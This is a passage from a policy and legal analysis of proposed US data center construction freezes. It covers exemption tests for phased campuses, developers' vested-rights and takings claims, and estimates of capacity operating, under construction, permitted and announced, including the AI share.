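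Earlier IRS guidance let a developer split the project up again at the deadline, so that turbines finished on time kept their protection even if others were late. This approach could suit a data center campus well. A single start of construction would cover every building, but each building would have to meet the deadline itself.

The IRS can usually examine these facts after the project is running, when the owner claims the credit, but an inspector enforcing a construction freeze has to know on the first day which crews must stop work. A local rule from Palm Beach County, Florida, is more useful for that purpose. *Article 2.E* of the county's development code ties the start of a development with several buildings to the first approved inspection of the first component of the primary structure, which gives everyone a date they can check. Land clearing and demolition do not count, and each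 later phase must start within four years of the one before. The developer still needs only an early piece of one building to meet the test.

### Eight buildings under different tests

Suppose a campus is planned to have eight buildings with 150 megawatts of IT power each, or 1,200 megawatts in total. Two buildings are energized, two are unfinished but have roofs, two have only foundations, and the last two sites are bare land. One company owns and operates the campus and has all the permits for the eight buildings, and the grid can supply them.

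The table shows how much capacity could eventually run under different freezes. In the tests applied to each building, only work at that building's own site counts.

| Rule | Buildings that can run | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Halt on all work, no exemptions | The two energized ones | 300 MW |
| Exempt each building with polluting equipment under way, as in EPA's proposal | The two energized ones, if the others have no generator work yet | 300 MW |
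| Exempt each building that is substantially built | The energized and roofed ones | 600 MW |
| Exempt each building where physical work has begun | All but the two on bare land | 900 MW |
| Exempt each building that has "commenced" under the Clean Air Act | The same six, plus the last two if binding contracts cover them | 900 or 1,200 MW |
| Exempt the whole campus once physical work has begun anywhere | All eight | 1,200 MW |
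| Exempt the whole campus once the developer has spent 5% of its cost | All eight | 1,200 MW |
| Exempt every building with its permits | All eight | 1,200 MW |

The most lenient rule protects 900 megawatts more than the strictest, enough to power roughly 700,000 H100 chips. Under the physical work test, two foundations are enough to protect 300 megawatts. If factory work also counted, as it does for the IRS, custom transformers ordered for the two bare sites could protect another 300.

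The permit-based result depends on the generous assumption that the developer has every permit. If the last two buildings had an air permit but no building permits yet, a rule that exempted "permitted projects" would have to specify which permit counts.

A drafter could also require exempt buildings to be energized by a deadline. By Epoch AI's default fit-out time, the two roofed buildings could open in about five months. The two with foundations would need somewhat less than 11 to 17 months, and the two on bare land roughly 12 to 20 months. The results would then be:

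- With a one-year deadline, the campus would probably end up with 600 to 900 megawatts, whether the exemption applied to the whole campus or to each building.
- With a two-year deadline, it could reach 900 megawatts under the physical work test for each building and 1,200 under a whole-campus exemption.
- With the IRS's four-year period, the deadline would make no difference unless the electricity arrived very late.

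A short deadline therefore makes the choice of starting test less important. It also gives developers less reason to pour a token foundation, since they would have to finish the building soon afterwards. But a developer could lose its exemption because a utility finished a substation late. If the drafter copied the IRS's list of excusable delays to fix this, the developers of most late campuses could probably find an excuse on it, since the list includes financing trouble and supply shortages.

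If the law requires a building to be energized but does not say how much of it must be running, a developer could connect the power, switch on one row of servers and claim an exemption for all 150 megawatts. It would be safer to exempt only the megawatts in operation on the deadline, or to require that most of the building's planned capacity be running.

### Separate owners, tenants and power plants

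If a second company owns the two bare sites, a whole-campus exemption that groups buildings by owner protects 900 megawatts instead of 1,200, because the second company has not started any work. The permit-based exemption still protects 1,200 megawatts, and the physical work test for each building still protects 900.

If the second company is a subsidiary of the first, the answer depends on whether the legal test is ownership or control. S.4214 groups sites under common control, and so do the air pollution rules in the Code of Federal Regulations. Companies sometimes put each building into a separate legal entity to finance it, so a test based only on legal ownership could treat a campus that one company runs as several separate sites. Control can be harder to establish, but courts do consider more than which company is the legal owner. National Law Review reports that in a case this year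 about a coke plant in Michigan, a federal court held several affiliates liable as "operators" along with the owner because they had so much control over the plant.

The owner of the two bare sites could also sell them to its neighbor just before the freeze so that a whole-campus exemption would cover them. Lawmakers could prevent this by basing the exemption on who owned the land on an earlier date, such as the day they introduced the bill.

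Leases create a similar problem. Suppose one landlord owns all eight buildings and leases the first six to one AI company and the last two to another. A whole-campus exemption protects 1,200 megawatts if the law groups buildings by owner, but 900 if it groups them by operator. It also matters whose work is exempt, because many landlords build the shell and leave the tenant to install the racks. If only the landlord's work is exempt, the landlord can finish the four partly built shells, but the tenant cannot put computers in them, and the campus stays at 300 megawatts. An exemption that attaches to the building would cover both the landlord's work and the tenant's.

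Suppose the grid can supply only the two energized buildings, and the other six depend on a gas plant that a separate company is building next door. At 1.3 watts of facility power per watt of IT power, the six buildings need about 1,170 megawatts from the plant. If the plant lacks its air permit and the freeze stops the state from issuing it, the campus stays at 300 megawatts of IT power under every test in the table. The Texas pause on permits "related to" data centers could have had this effect.

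If the plant already has its permit, the freeze's effect on it depends on whether it counts as part of the campus. Air pollution rules generally treat two facilities as one source only if they are on adjoining land, under common control and in the same industrial group. Power plants and data centers have different industry codes, so the plant would often be a separate source, although regulators sometimes group a facility with the one it mainly supports. A freeze that used this approach would probably not stop the plant, since it is not a data center. A freeze that defined the campus to include its power supply might stop the plant if construction on it had not started, unless the exemption covered the whole campus. Any deadline for energizing the buildings would in practice apply to the plant too. Gas plants take years to build, so with a one-year deadline the six buildings could easily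 lose their exemption even if their racks were ready.

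## Can the law stop a project that has already begun?

A developer whose building falls outside a freeze's exemptions can still go to court. Against a city or county, the best argument is usually a vested right, which lets a developer finish a project under the rules in force when it reached a certain stage. That argument doesn't work against Congress, so a developer halted by a federal statute would mostly have to ask the court for money.

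### Vested rights against a city or county

In most states, a developer gains a vested right by obtaining a valid permit and then doing substantial work or spending substantial money in good-faith reliance on it.

Many courts protect a project from a new law only if the developer already has a permit for the building itself. In *Avco Community Developers v. South Coast Regional Commission* (1976), a developer had graded its land and spent more than $2 million, partly on roads and drains. The California Supreme Court ruled against it because it had no building permits. A company that grades a whole data center campus but has building permits for only two of eight buildings might have no protection for the other six.

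Legal challenges can also block a permitted project. In Imperial County, California, a judge overturned the county's approval of a data center complex of nearly a million square feet because the county had skipped the environmental review (KPBS, *Court overturns approval of Imperial County data center, orders environmental review*, 2026). The developer still could not build, even though a court also struck down the county's emergency moratorium because there was too little evidence of an immediate threat (Dodd, *Imperial County judge rules on data center freeze*, 2026).

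Courts disagree about how much spending is "substantial". Some consider the amount and others its share of the project's total cost, and the choice makes a big difference for data centers. In Trenton, Ohio, voters approved a charter amendment on November 3 that prohibits building data centers above 25 megawatts. Prologis, a real estate company, was already preparing the site for a 250-megawatt data center, and it sued the city on November 12. It had a zoning certificate from December 2025 and had spent more than $42 million, according to *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US* (Giella, 2026). That is a large amount, but only about half a percent of the cost of a data center that size with its chips, based on Epoch AI's figure for typical costs.

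Prologis seems to have the better case. In *Gibson v. City of Oberlin* (1960), the Ohio Supreme Court held that an owner whose permit application complies with the current zoning is entitled to the permit even if the city later changes it. Prologis already has building permits, according to WVXU's *Developer sues Trenton over voter-approved data center ban* (2026). Nick Owens, a lawyer who helped with ten Ohio charter campaigns like Trenton's, argues that Prologis has done only site work and that Ohio courts have not settled when a project this large gains vested rights (WCPO's *Trenton voters approve Issue 17, limiting new data centers to 25 megawatts*).

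Thor Equities is making a similar argument against the city of Urbana, Ohio, on weaker facts. Thor has spent over $19 million and filed its site plan a month before the city's moratorium, but the zoning board rejected the plan shortly after Thor filed it, according to WYSO's *Urbana backed down from rules paving way for big data centers* (2026). Thor probably has to show that the rejection was wrong before it can benefit from the rules that applied before the moratorium.

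On a phased campus, work on one building sometimes protects the others. In *Telimar Homes v. Miller* (1961), a New York appeals court let a developer finish a housing subdivision under the old zoning because its work on the first section was part of one overall plan. A data center developer could point to a substation or water main sized for the whole campus as evidence of such a plan. A development agreement would be safer. This is a contract, available in many states, in which the local government promises not to change its rules for a particular project for some years.

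### States that protect developers earlier

Texas courts traditionally gave developers only limited protection, based on fairness, according to the Texas Real Estate Research Center. The legislature then gave them much stronger protection. Under chapter 245 of the Texas Local Government Code, *Issuance of Local Permits*, the local rules in effect when a developer files its first application govern every local permit the project needs, as long as the application gives fair notice of the project. A developer could therefore file one plan for eight buildings and protect all of them before construction starts.

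This protection can expire if the developer makes no progress for five years, but progress is easy to show. Applying for another necessary permit is enough, and so is spending 5% of the land's appraised value on development. For a $20 million site, that is $1 million, even if the finished campus would cost $50 billion.

Chapter 245 does not cover rules on utility connections or some kinds of city zoning, and an application to one authority does not necessarily bind another. In 2010, the Court of Civil Appeals of Texas ruled that a company could not lock in the City of Austin's permit rules with an application it had filed with Travis County before its land came under the city's jurisdiction.

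Virginia's statute is closer to the majority rule but more generous about the kind of approval. Under the Code of Virginia's *Vested rights not impaired; nonconforming uses*, a landowner needs three things:

- a "significant affirmative governmental act" that allows a specific project, such as a rezoning for a specific use or density, a special-use permit or an approved site plan
- good-faith reliance on that act
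- extensive obligations or substantial expenses in diligent pursuit of the project

Signed contracts can count as obligations, so a developer may have a vested right before it has built much. If the county rezoned the whole eight-building campus for a stated density, spending on the first two buildings might protect all eight, though a court could treat later phases as separate projects. An informal assurance is not enough. In *Board of Supervisors of Prince George County v. McQueen* (McClanahan 2014), the Virginia Supreme Court held that a zoning administrator's letter confirming compliance gave the landowner no vested right.

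North Carolina lets a developer choose the rules in force when it applied for a permit, and its statute on local moratoria exempts several kinds of pending and approved projects unless there is an imminent threat to health or safety. Chatham County adopted a one-year moratorium in February after a developer had proposed a 750-megawatt project, mainly for cryptocurrency mining. The developer, Eco TIP (2026), claimed vested rights and the right to choose the earlier rules, and also challenged the moratorium itself. It had spent $11 million, a tiny share of what such a project costs. A state judge ruled for the developer in September (Beck, 2026, *NC Judge Exempts Data Center Developer From One-Year Ban*).

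### State agencies, legislatures and governors

The statutes in Texas and Virginia mainly restrain local governments. Texas's Chapter 245 applies only to agencies of cities, counties and other political subdivisions. It would not have helped a developer against either of Governor Abbott's pauses, because TCEQ is a state agency and ERCOT's hold concerns grid connections. Virginia's statute protects against later changes to a zoning ordinance but does not entitle anyone to an air permit from the state.

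A legislature can also amend its own vesting statute or pass a freeze that overrides it. The developer then has to rely on the state or federal constitution. Several state constitutions, including those of Texas and Ohio, prohibit retroactive laws. In *Robinson v. Crown Cork & Seal* (2010), the Texas Supreme Court said judges should weigh the public interest behind a retroactive law, the nature of the right it impairs and the extent of the impairment. Under this test, a Texas statute that stopped work on permitted buildings would face a serious challenge, while one that only stopped agencies from accepting new applications would be much safer.

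Governors have less power than legislatures. They can usually tell agencies how to use the discretion a statute gives them, but they cannot create a new ban on private construction or excuse an agency from a duty the legislature has imposed. New York's environmental department has statutory deadlines for deciding many permits once an application is complete, which may be why Governor Hochul's order exempts applications that were complete by July 14.

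The New Mexico Supreme Court enforced this limit in *New Energy Economy v. Martinez* (2011). Governor Susana Martinez had suspended pending regulations by executive order, and the court ordered officials to publish environmental rules that the state had already adopted. Governor-elect Haaland could probably tell her environment department to slow discretionary permits. It would be much harder for her to stop construction that the state has already permitted, or to prevent a county from issuing its own permits.

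Texas governor-elect Hinojosa has promised a moratorium for January, but Abbott appointed the commissioners who run TCEQ and the state utility regulator. The Texas constitution allows a governor to remove only their own appointees, with the consent of two thirds of the senators present. Unless a declared emergency gives Hinojosa broader powers, her moratorium depends largely on the cooperation of those commissioners or on a new law.

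A president also needs authority from the Constitution or a statute. The Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) because he had neither. A later president could try to hold up federal permits, but most data centers stand on private land and get their air permits from states. Federal stop-work orders can also fail in court. In August 2025 the Interior Department halted work on Revolution Wind, an offshore wind farm about 80% complete, and a month later a federal judge let it resume. The judge could consider whether the agency had given adequate reasons for its order, a standard Congress does not have to meet when it passes a law.

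### Why Congress can go further

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, a valid federal statute overrides conflicting state law. A developer with a vested right to build under Virginia law could therefore still have to stop if Congress passed S.4214, the Sanders bill. Congress can almost certainly regulate the construction of large AI data centers under its power over interstate commerce. It could not order county officials to withhold building permits, because *Printz v. United States* (1997) forbids Congress from making local officials carry out a federal program. S.4214 avoids this by prohibiting the construction directly.

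The developer could argue that freezing half-built projects is so unfair that it violates the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process. If a court agreed, it could block the law and let work continue. But under *Pension Benefit Guaranty Corp. v. R.A. Gray & Co.* (1984), courts uphold retroactive economic laws if Congress had a legitimate purpose and chose a rational means. In *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998), five justices did reject a retroactive law that charged a company for miners' health benefits decades after it had left the coal business, but they could not agree on a reason. A construction freeze is easier to defend because it forbids future work and does not punish anyone for past work.

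A takings claim is more promising. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property, and a regulation can restrict the use of property so severely that it counts as a taking.

In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Supreme Court held that an owner is normally entitled to compensation if a regulation eliminates all economically beneficial use of the land. Owners rarely win under this rule. Carol Brown and Dwight Merriam, in *On the Twenty-Fifth Anniversary of Lucas* (2017), found 27 successful claims in more than 1,700 cases. A data center developer would hardly ever lose all economically beneficial use, because it could usually sell the land or use it for warehouses. Under S.4214, it could even finish the building as an ordinary storage facility with air-cooled racks.

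The length of the freeze matters too. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Court held that a 32-month building moratorium around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking, because the land would regain its value when the moratorium ended. But the Court suggested that judges should be more suspicious of a moratorium longer than a year. S.4214 has no end date, so a developer could argue that the freeze is permanent. The government would answer that Congress can lift it at any time.

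### A half-built campus under *Penn Central*

Courts judge claims of less than a total loss under the test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), in which the Supreme Court let the city block an office tower above Grand Central Terminal without paying the owner. They weigh the economic impact on the owner, the interference with its investment-backed expectations, and the character of the government's action.

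In the earlier example of an eight-building campus, two buildings are running, two have roofs, two are at the foundation stage and two sites are still bare. Each 150-megawatt building costs about $2.1 billion without its computing hardware, according to Epoch AI's figures. If the developer has spent half of that on each roofed building and a tenth on each foundation, an open-ended federal freeze would strand about $2.5 billion in unfinished buildings.

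**Economic impact.** The developer would argue that it has billions of dollars in buildings that earn nothing, and that it must keep paying interest on its loans without knowing when it can finish. The government would answer that two buildings still earn money, that the land and substation keep some value, and that the developer can use its chips elsewhere. Much depends on whether the court considers the whole campus or each building separately. In *Murr v. Wisconsin* (2017), the Supreme Court treated two adjoining lots as one property. The developer's position is awkward because it wants the campus treated as one project when it seeks an exemption but as eight properties when it seeks compensation.

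Two federal appeals court decisions give some idea of how large a loss must be to count as a taking. Both concerned laws that prevented owners of subsidized apartments from paying off their mortgages early and leaving a housing program. In *Cienega Gardens v. United States* (2003), the court found a taking where the owners had lost 96% of their return. In *CCA Associates v. United States* (2011), a loss of 18% measured over the property's life was not enough. A one-year halt to a campus meant to operate for decades would probably be closer to the second case. The developer would have a much stronger claim if the freeze lasted many years.

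**Expectations** are the developer's best factor. The developer had every permit, no federal law restricted data center construction when it started building, and its lenders relied on that. A vested right under state law does not bind Congress, but it would help prove that the expectation was reasonable. The government would reply that developers had warning from March 2026, when Sanders introduced his bill, and kept building anyway. That reply is weaker for a building started in 2025 than for a foundation poured last month, and it is strongest for the two bare sites.

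**Character of the action.** The government would describe the freeze as a general safety law that protects the public from dangerous AI and does not seize or occupy anyone's property. The developer would say that Congress had made a few companies pay for a benefit to everyone. It could add that a total stop on construction is harsher than most safety rules, which let owners continue if they meet certain conditions.

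The government would probably win a case over the bare sites, but either side could win over the roofed buildings if the freeze lasted several years. Courts are reluctant to find that a regulation is a taking. James Krier and Stewart Sterk examined more than 2,000 decisions in *An Empirical Study of Implicit Takings* (2016) and found that such claims almost always failed. But most of those owners did not have billions of dollars in half-finished buildings, so this developer probably has a better chance than the overall failure rate suggests.

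### Permission to build or compensation

If the developer wins its takings case, it gets money but still can't finish the building. In *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019), the Supreme Court said that judges generally should not block a taking if the owner can get compensation later. Large claims against the United States go to the Court of Federal Claims, which could order the government to pay for the unfinished buildings but could not normally order it to let work continue. These cases can also take years. The apartment owners in *Cienega Gardens* won their ruling 13 years after Congress passed the second of the two laws they challenged.

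A developer who shows that a freeze is invalid, or that its project has a vested right, can keep building and eventually add capacity. Such a challenge is much more likely to succeed against a county than against Congress. The threat of having to pay can also be enough to make a small government drop its freeze. RCM Hill, which planned a 1,235-megawatt data center in Hill County, Texas, asked a federal court to block the county's moratorium and to award damages that it estimated at more than $100 million, according to KXXV's *$100M lawsuit filed against Hill County officials over data center moratorium*. The company also argued that Texas counties had no authority to adopt a moratorium, which The National Law Review's *Machines Fight Back* (2026) considered perhaps the strongest objection. The county repealed the moratorium unanimously (The Texas Tribune, 2026) before any court had decided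 whether it was a taking.

Commissioners in Forsyth County, North Carolina, rejected a six-month data center moratorium after their attorney advised them to set money aside for a possible lawsuit (WFAE's *Forsyth rejects data center moratorium proposal over legal concerns* (2026)). The proposal covered only new projects, so the legal risk was probably lower than they feared. Congress has far more money than a county and less reason to fear a single lawsuit.

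Developers who have bought land but lack approvals have had a harder time. DC BLOX spent roughly $23 million on a site in Nashville before the city paused data center permits. WTVF's *Federal judge dismisses DC BLOX's lawsuit over proposed Nashville data center* reports that the judge dismissed all nine of the company's claims, partly because it had not made clear what property right it had lost. He allowed it to revise three claims and left the questions of Tennessee law to state courts. Petrus (2026), in *Data center developer sues Gibraltar, claiming moratorium unlawfully halted project*, reports that two companies are suing Gibraltar, Michigan, over a moratorium that stopped their application. They may face the same difficulty.

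Even a developer with a good case can lose a year or more waiting for a decision, so preliminary injunctions matter. A Missouri judge denied one against Springfield's moratorium in November because the developer had not shown irreparable harm. Companies linked to the same developer had won an injunction against Benton County a month earlier, according to KSMU's *Injunction denied in Springfield data center moratorium case* (2026).

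Prologis is in a better position because work in Trenton was continuing in mid-November while its lawsuit was pending, according to *Prologis sues Trenton over voter-approved data center restrictions* (Knobel, 2026). The residents behind the ban have asked to join the case because they don't trust the city to defend it. In WVXU's *Trenton residents intervene to protect voter-approved data center ban after developer’s challenge* (2026), they say the city had sided with Prologis in trying to keep the measure off the ballot. If the court keeps the residents out, Prologis and the city could settle on terms that let the data center go ahead.

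## How many gigawatts are already permitted, financed or being built?

Operating US data centers have a capacity of about 63 GW, and developers are building roughly 55 GW more. Developers may also hold approvals for about 25 GW that they have not started building, though that number is very uncertain. They have announced several hundred gigawatts beyond that, but will probably never build most of it.

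| Stage in late 2026 | Central estimate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Operating | 63 GW | 60 to 80 GW |
| Under construction | 55 GW | 49 to 86 GW |
| Approved but not begun | 26 GW | 5 to 47 GW |
| Announced, with approvals still missing | 360 GW | 200 to 380 GW |

Most of the underlying counts come from firms that sell data to investors, utilities and builders. They publish only totals and a few examples, so one firm's list is hard to check against another's.

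### Operating and under construction

Sources disagree least about operating capacity. Cleanview's *Voters Will Soon Decide the Fate of America’s Trillion Dollar AI Buildout* (2026), which draws on the firm's tracker of individual projects, puts it at 62.7 GW in October. S&P Global had counted 62.2 GW in March, but developers opened a lot of capacity between those months, so the two counts agree slightly less than they appear to. Goldman Sachs expects 64 GW at the end of 2026 and 90 GW a year later, according to CNA's *Goldman sees US data center growth intact despite opposition* (2026).

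Some totals differ widely from these. The property firm CBRE found 10.9 GW in the first half of 2026, but only in what it calls primary markets (Vincent 2026, *CBRE*). Bloom Energy, which sells on-site power equipment to data centers, estimated 80 GW for 2025, according to Semafor's *US data center load set to double by 2028, report finds* (2026).

For capacity under construction, Cleanview gave a national total of 56.7 GW just after the November elections. Other forecasters' numbers lead to similar totals with a little arithmetic:

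- Developers have announced 300 GW for 2027 to 2030, of which 191 GW is due in the last two years. That leaves 109 GW for 2027 and 2028. Rystad Energy found about half of it under construction or roofed, or about 55 GW.
- Goldman Sachs expects developers to add 26 GW in 2027 and about 52 GW in 2028. Roughly half of the 2028 capacity is not yet under construction, according to HeadTopics' *Goldman Sachs Forecasts 52 Gigawatts of US Data Center Power by 2028* (2026). If nearly everything due in 2027 is under way, the total is about 52 GW.
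- The research firm SemiAnalysis expects 38 GW of IT power to open in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* (2026). Walls or frames are going up for 22 GW of it, and the other 16 GW is mostly financed, with site work in progress. In facility power, at a ratio of 1.3, the 38 GW becomes 49 GW, before counting any buildings due in 2028.

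The firms probably rely on many of the same permits and satellite images, so their estimates are not fully independent. Still, the true figure seems unlikely to be far below 50 GW.

The total could be much higher. In *The election's data center glitch*, Dabbs cites a research note from the data firm Aterio that puts capacity under construction at 86 GW, including 22.5 GW that is 75% complete.

Much lower counts circulated earlier in the year. Sightline, a market research firm, counted 5 GW under construction for 2026, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Sightline's list had about 12 GW due that year, so its count contributed to a widely repeated claim that half of the year's capacity faced delay or cancellation. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros replied in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (2026) that the two largest cloud companies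 alone were building more than 5 GW for themselves. They write for SemiAnalysis, which sells a competing forecast, but other firms' estimates also point to a higher total. Goldman Sachs expects 18 GW of additions in 2026, and SynMax, which tracks sites by satellite, estimated 14 to 16 GW. Few of those buildings can have been started after February.

The investment bank Jefferies was also more pessimistic. In June it found that developers had not begun substantial construction on as much as 80% of the capacity planned for 2027 and 2028, according to The Register. Five months later, Rystad put the share for the same years at about half. Developers started a lot of work in between, and Jefferies may not have counted foundations alone as "substantial" construction. Capacity under construction had already grown by 48% between December and June, according to the property firm Cushman & Wakefield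 in The National's *Democrats’ midterm gains put US data centre boom under pressure* (2026).

### Permitted or financed but not begun

Capacity that is approved but not yet under construction is the hardest to measure. The best starting point is Rystad Energy's estimate that 16% of expected capacity still needs approval. Rystad expects developers to add 121 GW from 2027 to 2030. If the 16% applies to all of that, 102 GW already has its approvals. Subtracting the 55 GW under construction leaves 47 GW that developers could start building immediately.

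The 16% may instead refer only to 2027 and 2028, for which Rystad expects 72 GW. In that case 60 GW has been approved, and about 5 GW of that has not started construction. The first reading fits Rystad's wording better, but it would be surprising if developers already had every permit for most of the buildings due in 2030. The central estimate of 26 GW is the midpoint between the two readings.

Both subtractions also assume that everything under construction is fully approved. If some of it still lacks a permit or a grid connection, more approved capacity is waiting to start than either result shows.

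Financing does not correspond to any one stage in the sequence. SemiAnalysis counts 16 GW of mostly financed IT power, or about 21 GW of facility power, at sites where work has started but no structure has gone up yet. This capacity would count as begun under a rule that accepts land clearing, but not under one that requires a foundation.

Knuhtsen and colleagues use a broader test of whether a project is serious. The developer should have at least two, and preferably all three, of land control, a defined power supply, and permits. Orders for equipment with long delivery times are further evidence, because suppliers want money up front. Buyers of on-site power systems now typically prepay 10 to 15% to hold their place in the queue. A freeze that exempted projects meeting such tests would protect many before any digging, much like the rejected Maine amendment, which used land and electricity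 as criteria.

Experienced builders gain most of their speed advantage over inexperienced ones before construction begins. The largest cloud companies take 5.3 years to develop a data center and others take 8.4, according to BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026). The largest companies spend 3 of those years before construction and 2.3 on construction itself, while others spend 5.7 and 2.7. Capacity under construction is therefore fairly likely to open eventually, whoever owns it, but whether planned capacity opens depends heavily on the owner.

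### Merely announced

Cleanview counts 158.6 GW of planned capacity in states whose governor backs a pause. That is 41% of its national total, so the total is about 387 GW, which appears to exclude projects under construction. Rystad's 300 GW includes them, but it covers only projects due by 2030 and leaves out cancelled ones.

Announcing a data center requires little commitment. Aterio (2026) counted 169.65 GW of announcements in 2025 alone. One of the projects that Knuhtsen and colleagues examined, Data City, was planned as a 5 GW campus with its first 300 MW running in 2026. Its developer's website had little more than a contact button, and satellite images showed no work on the site. BloombergNEF found that companies that had never built a data center were behind 52 of the 100 largest US projects, and that those 52 projects totaled 87 GW.

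Requests for grid connections overstate future construction even more, because a developer can ask for power at several sites and build at only one. In April, ERCOT was assessing more than 410 GW of requests from large users, almost five times the highest demand its grid has served. Data centers made up over 87% of that, or about 357 GW. Knuhtsen and colleagues classified 311 GW of the data center requests as "phantom" demand, which leaves roughly 46 GW. Cleanview's list of named projects includes 88.4 GW planned in Texas, so even that list may contain a lot of capacity that nobody will build.

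Forecasters disagree about how much capacity will be built. BloombergNEF expects 118 GW of installed US capacity by 2030, which would mean adding about 54 GW after the end of 2026. S&P Global projects 151.7 GW by 2030, or about 88 GW of additions. Rystad's forecast of 121 GW of additions is more than twice BloombergNEF's. These forecasts can change a lot within a year. BloombergNEF raised its forecast by 52% in seven months, mainly because developers announced another 101 GW.

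### One campus, several totals

Capacity estimates for the same site plans can differ depending on whether they include overhead. Microsoft plans three campuses of five buildings each in Catawba County, North Carolina. Public filings suggest 48 MW of IT power per building, or 720 MW in total. Aterio's *Microsoft Restarts 810 MW North Carolina Data Center Build After Seven-Month Pause* includes cooling, redundancy and other overhead, and estimates 54 MW per building, or 810 MW in total.

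The number of buildings counted affects the total much more than the choice of unit. Early in 2026, Aterio saw crews working on concrete slabs at one campus and on grading and substations at the others. It expected the first three buildings to open around the end of 2027 and the remaining 12 later, possibly as late as 2032. Counting the whole program gives 810 MW under construction, while counting only the first three buildings gives 162 MW. If Aterio counts most phased campuses in full, that would help explain why its national total is so far above Cleanview's.

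Average consumption can also be mistaken for capacity. The think tank CSIS (2025) lists Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's estimates as 20 GW in 2023 and 74 to 132 GW by 2028. The 2023 figure is average consumption (176 terawatt-hours spread over the 8,760 hours of the year), while the 2028 range is capacity, half of which the laboratory assumed data centers would use on average. On that assumption, capacity in 2023 was about 40 GW, so the projected growth was by a factor of roughly two to three, rather than the four to seven obtained by comparing the listed figures directly.

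Goldman Sachs publishes figures for both demand and capacity. Its *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) put demand at 31 GW in 2025. The bank's October note added 12 GW for 2026, which makes 43 GW of demand against 64 GW of capacity. That ratio, about two thirds, is normal for data centers, so mistaking demand for capacity would understate capacity by about a third.

### Capacity exposed to state and local pauses

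Nine states now have a governor or governor-elect who has promised or imposed a pause, according to Cleanview, and they hold the 158.6 GW mentioned above. More than half of this exposed capacity is in Texas. The other eight states hold about 70 GW, or 18% of the national total, led by Ohio with 21.9 GW and Georgia with 20.2 GW. Two weeks before the election, Cleanview had put Georgia's unstarted capacity at 15.1 GW, so either it found new projects or the November figure includes some work already under way.

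The National calculated from Cleanview's data that 37% of planned capacity is in the five states where Democrats took the governorship from Republicans. Rystad's 77% covers every state that will have a Democratic governor. It is not the share that a freeze threatens, because most of the winners campaigned on making data centers pay for their grid costs.

Pauses could stop less than Cleanview's 158.6 GW, because much of it would never open anyway. Rystad counts about 245 GW announced for 2027 to 2030 that is not under construction, and expects about 66 GW of it, or 27%, to be built. The same share of Cleanview's total is about 43 GW. Pauses on approvals would affect still less. Rystad's 16% amounts to about 19 GW nationwide, and 41% of that is 8 GW. The exposed amount could be somewhat larger if unapproved projects cluster in Texas, where ERCOT's hold affects campuses that otherwise have their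 permits.

Local freezes have had little effect so far. SemiAnalysis compared active restrictions with individual project records and found about 20 GW in areas with enacted local moratoria, according to Tom's Hardware. It expected those moratoria to delay only about 1.5 GW, because many projects already had approvals and some moratoria will end before the developer needs the next permit. It expected New York's statewide pause to delay another 0.8 GW. Michigan's 45 local moratoria affect essentially none of the projects SemiAnalysis tracks. The analysis did not include the Texas pause on environmental permits, which was then in force and could have affected far more capacity.

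Live in the Future's *America's Compute NIMBYs Have Frozen 38 GW of Data Center Capacity* (2026) attributes a much larger figure to Bernstein Research, 38 GW of "stranded" North American capacity, and compares it with an operating US fleet of 15 GW. The 38 GW is probably a worldwide total, because the article also gives a global pipeline of 338 GW and a stranded share of 11%, which works out to about 37 GW. The 15 GW is also wrong, as the US fleet is about four times larger. The article acknowledges that Bernstein's figure does not separate canceled projects from those that moved to another county.

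### How much of it is for AI?

The totals so far include data centers for email, banking, video and ordinary cloud services. AI accounts for 15 to 25% of the electricity that US data centers use today, according to Energy Central's summary of research by the Electric Power Research Institute. If the same share applied to 63 GW of capacity, AI would account for 9 to 16 GW.

AI's share of new construction must be higher than its share of existing capacity, since the latter is rising. Goldman Sachs' *Is There Enough Data Center Capacity for AI?* (December 2025) predicted that AI's share of total capacity would double to 30% within two years. If the US follows that path, AI capacity will grow from 15% of 46 GW at the end of 2025 to 30% of 90 GW at the end of 2027. AI would then account for 20 GW of the 44 GW added, or about 45%.

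BloombergNEF's forecast implies a higher AI share of new capacity. BloombergNEF expects the US to have 194 GW of data centers by 2035, with AI accounting for more than half. If AI accounts for just half, or 97 GW, it must make up 62 to 67% of the capacity developers add from now on. CSIS's estimate of 84 GW of AI data centers by 2030 is consistent with this, since it would be 55% of S&P Global's total for that year.

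A reasonable central assumption is that 60% of the capacity under construction is for AI, with a range of 45% to 75%. Applied to Cleanview's 56.7 GW, these shares give 34 GW for AI, with a range of 26 to 43 GW. The 34 GW corresponds to about 26 GW of IT power. The high case assumes that the largest new campuses, which account for much of the growth, are almost entirely for AI.

The developers of the most capable models will get only part of the 34 GW, because cloud companies also use AI chips for advertising and recommendations and to serve many smaller customers. The Sanders bill would halt more than the AI share, though, because it also covers larger sites that are merely equipped for AI chips. Builders who want the option of AI tenants would install that equipment anyway.

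### What would survive each exemption

These estimates assume a national freeze on physical work that starts in early December and covers all data centers. They include only capacity that is not yet operating.

If only substantially built structures are exempt, the central estimate is the 22.5 GW that Aterio lists as 75% complete, which is 26% of its total. The low estimate applies the same percentage to Cleanview's smaller total. The high estimate is 29 GW of facility power, equivalent to 22 GW of IT power, and includes every building where SemiAnalysis sees walls or frames going up. Some of those buildings are surely less than half finished.

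For an exemption that requires at least a foundation at each building, the estimates range from 29 GW to 56.7 GW. The low figure is the same SemiAnalysis number, which covers only buildings due in 2027. The high figure is Cleanview's total, which may include some bare ground on phased campuses. For an exemption that covers whole campuses, the range is from Cleanview's 56.7 GW to Aterio's 86 GW. This exemption could protect even more if Cleanview and Aterio list some later phases of active campuses as planned and so leave them out of their totals. The central figure for each exemption is the midpoint of its range.

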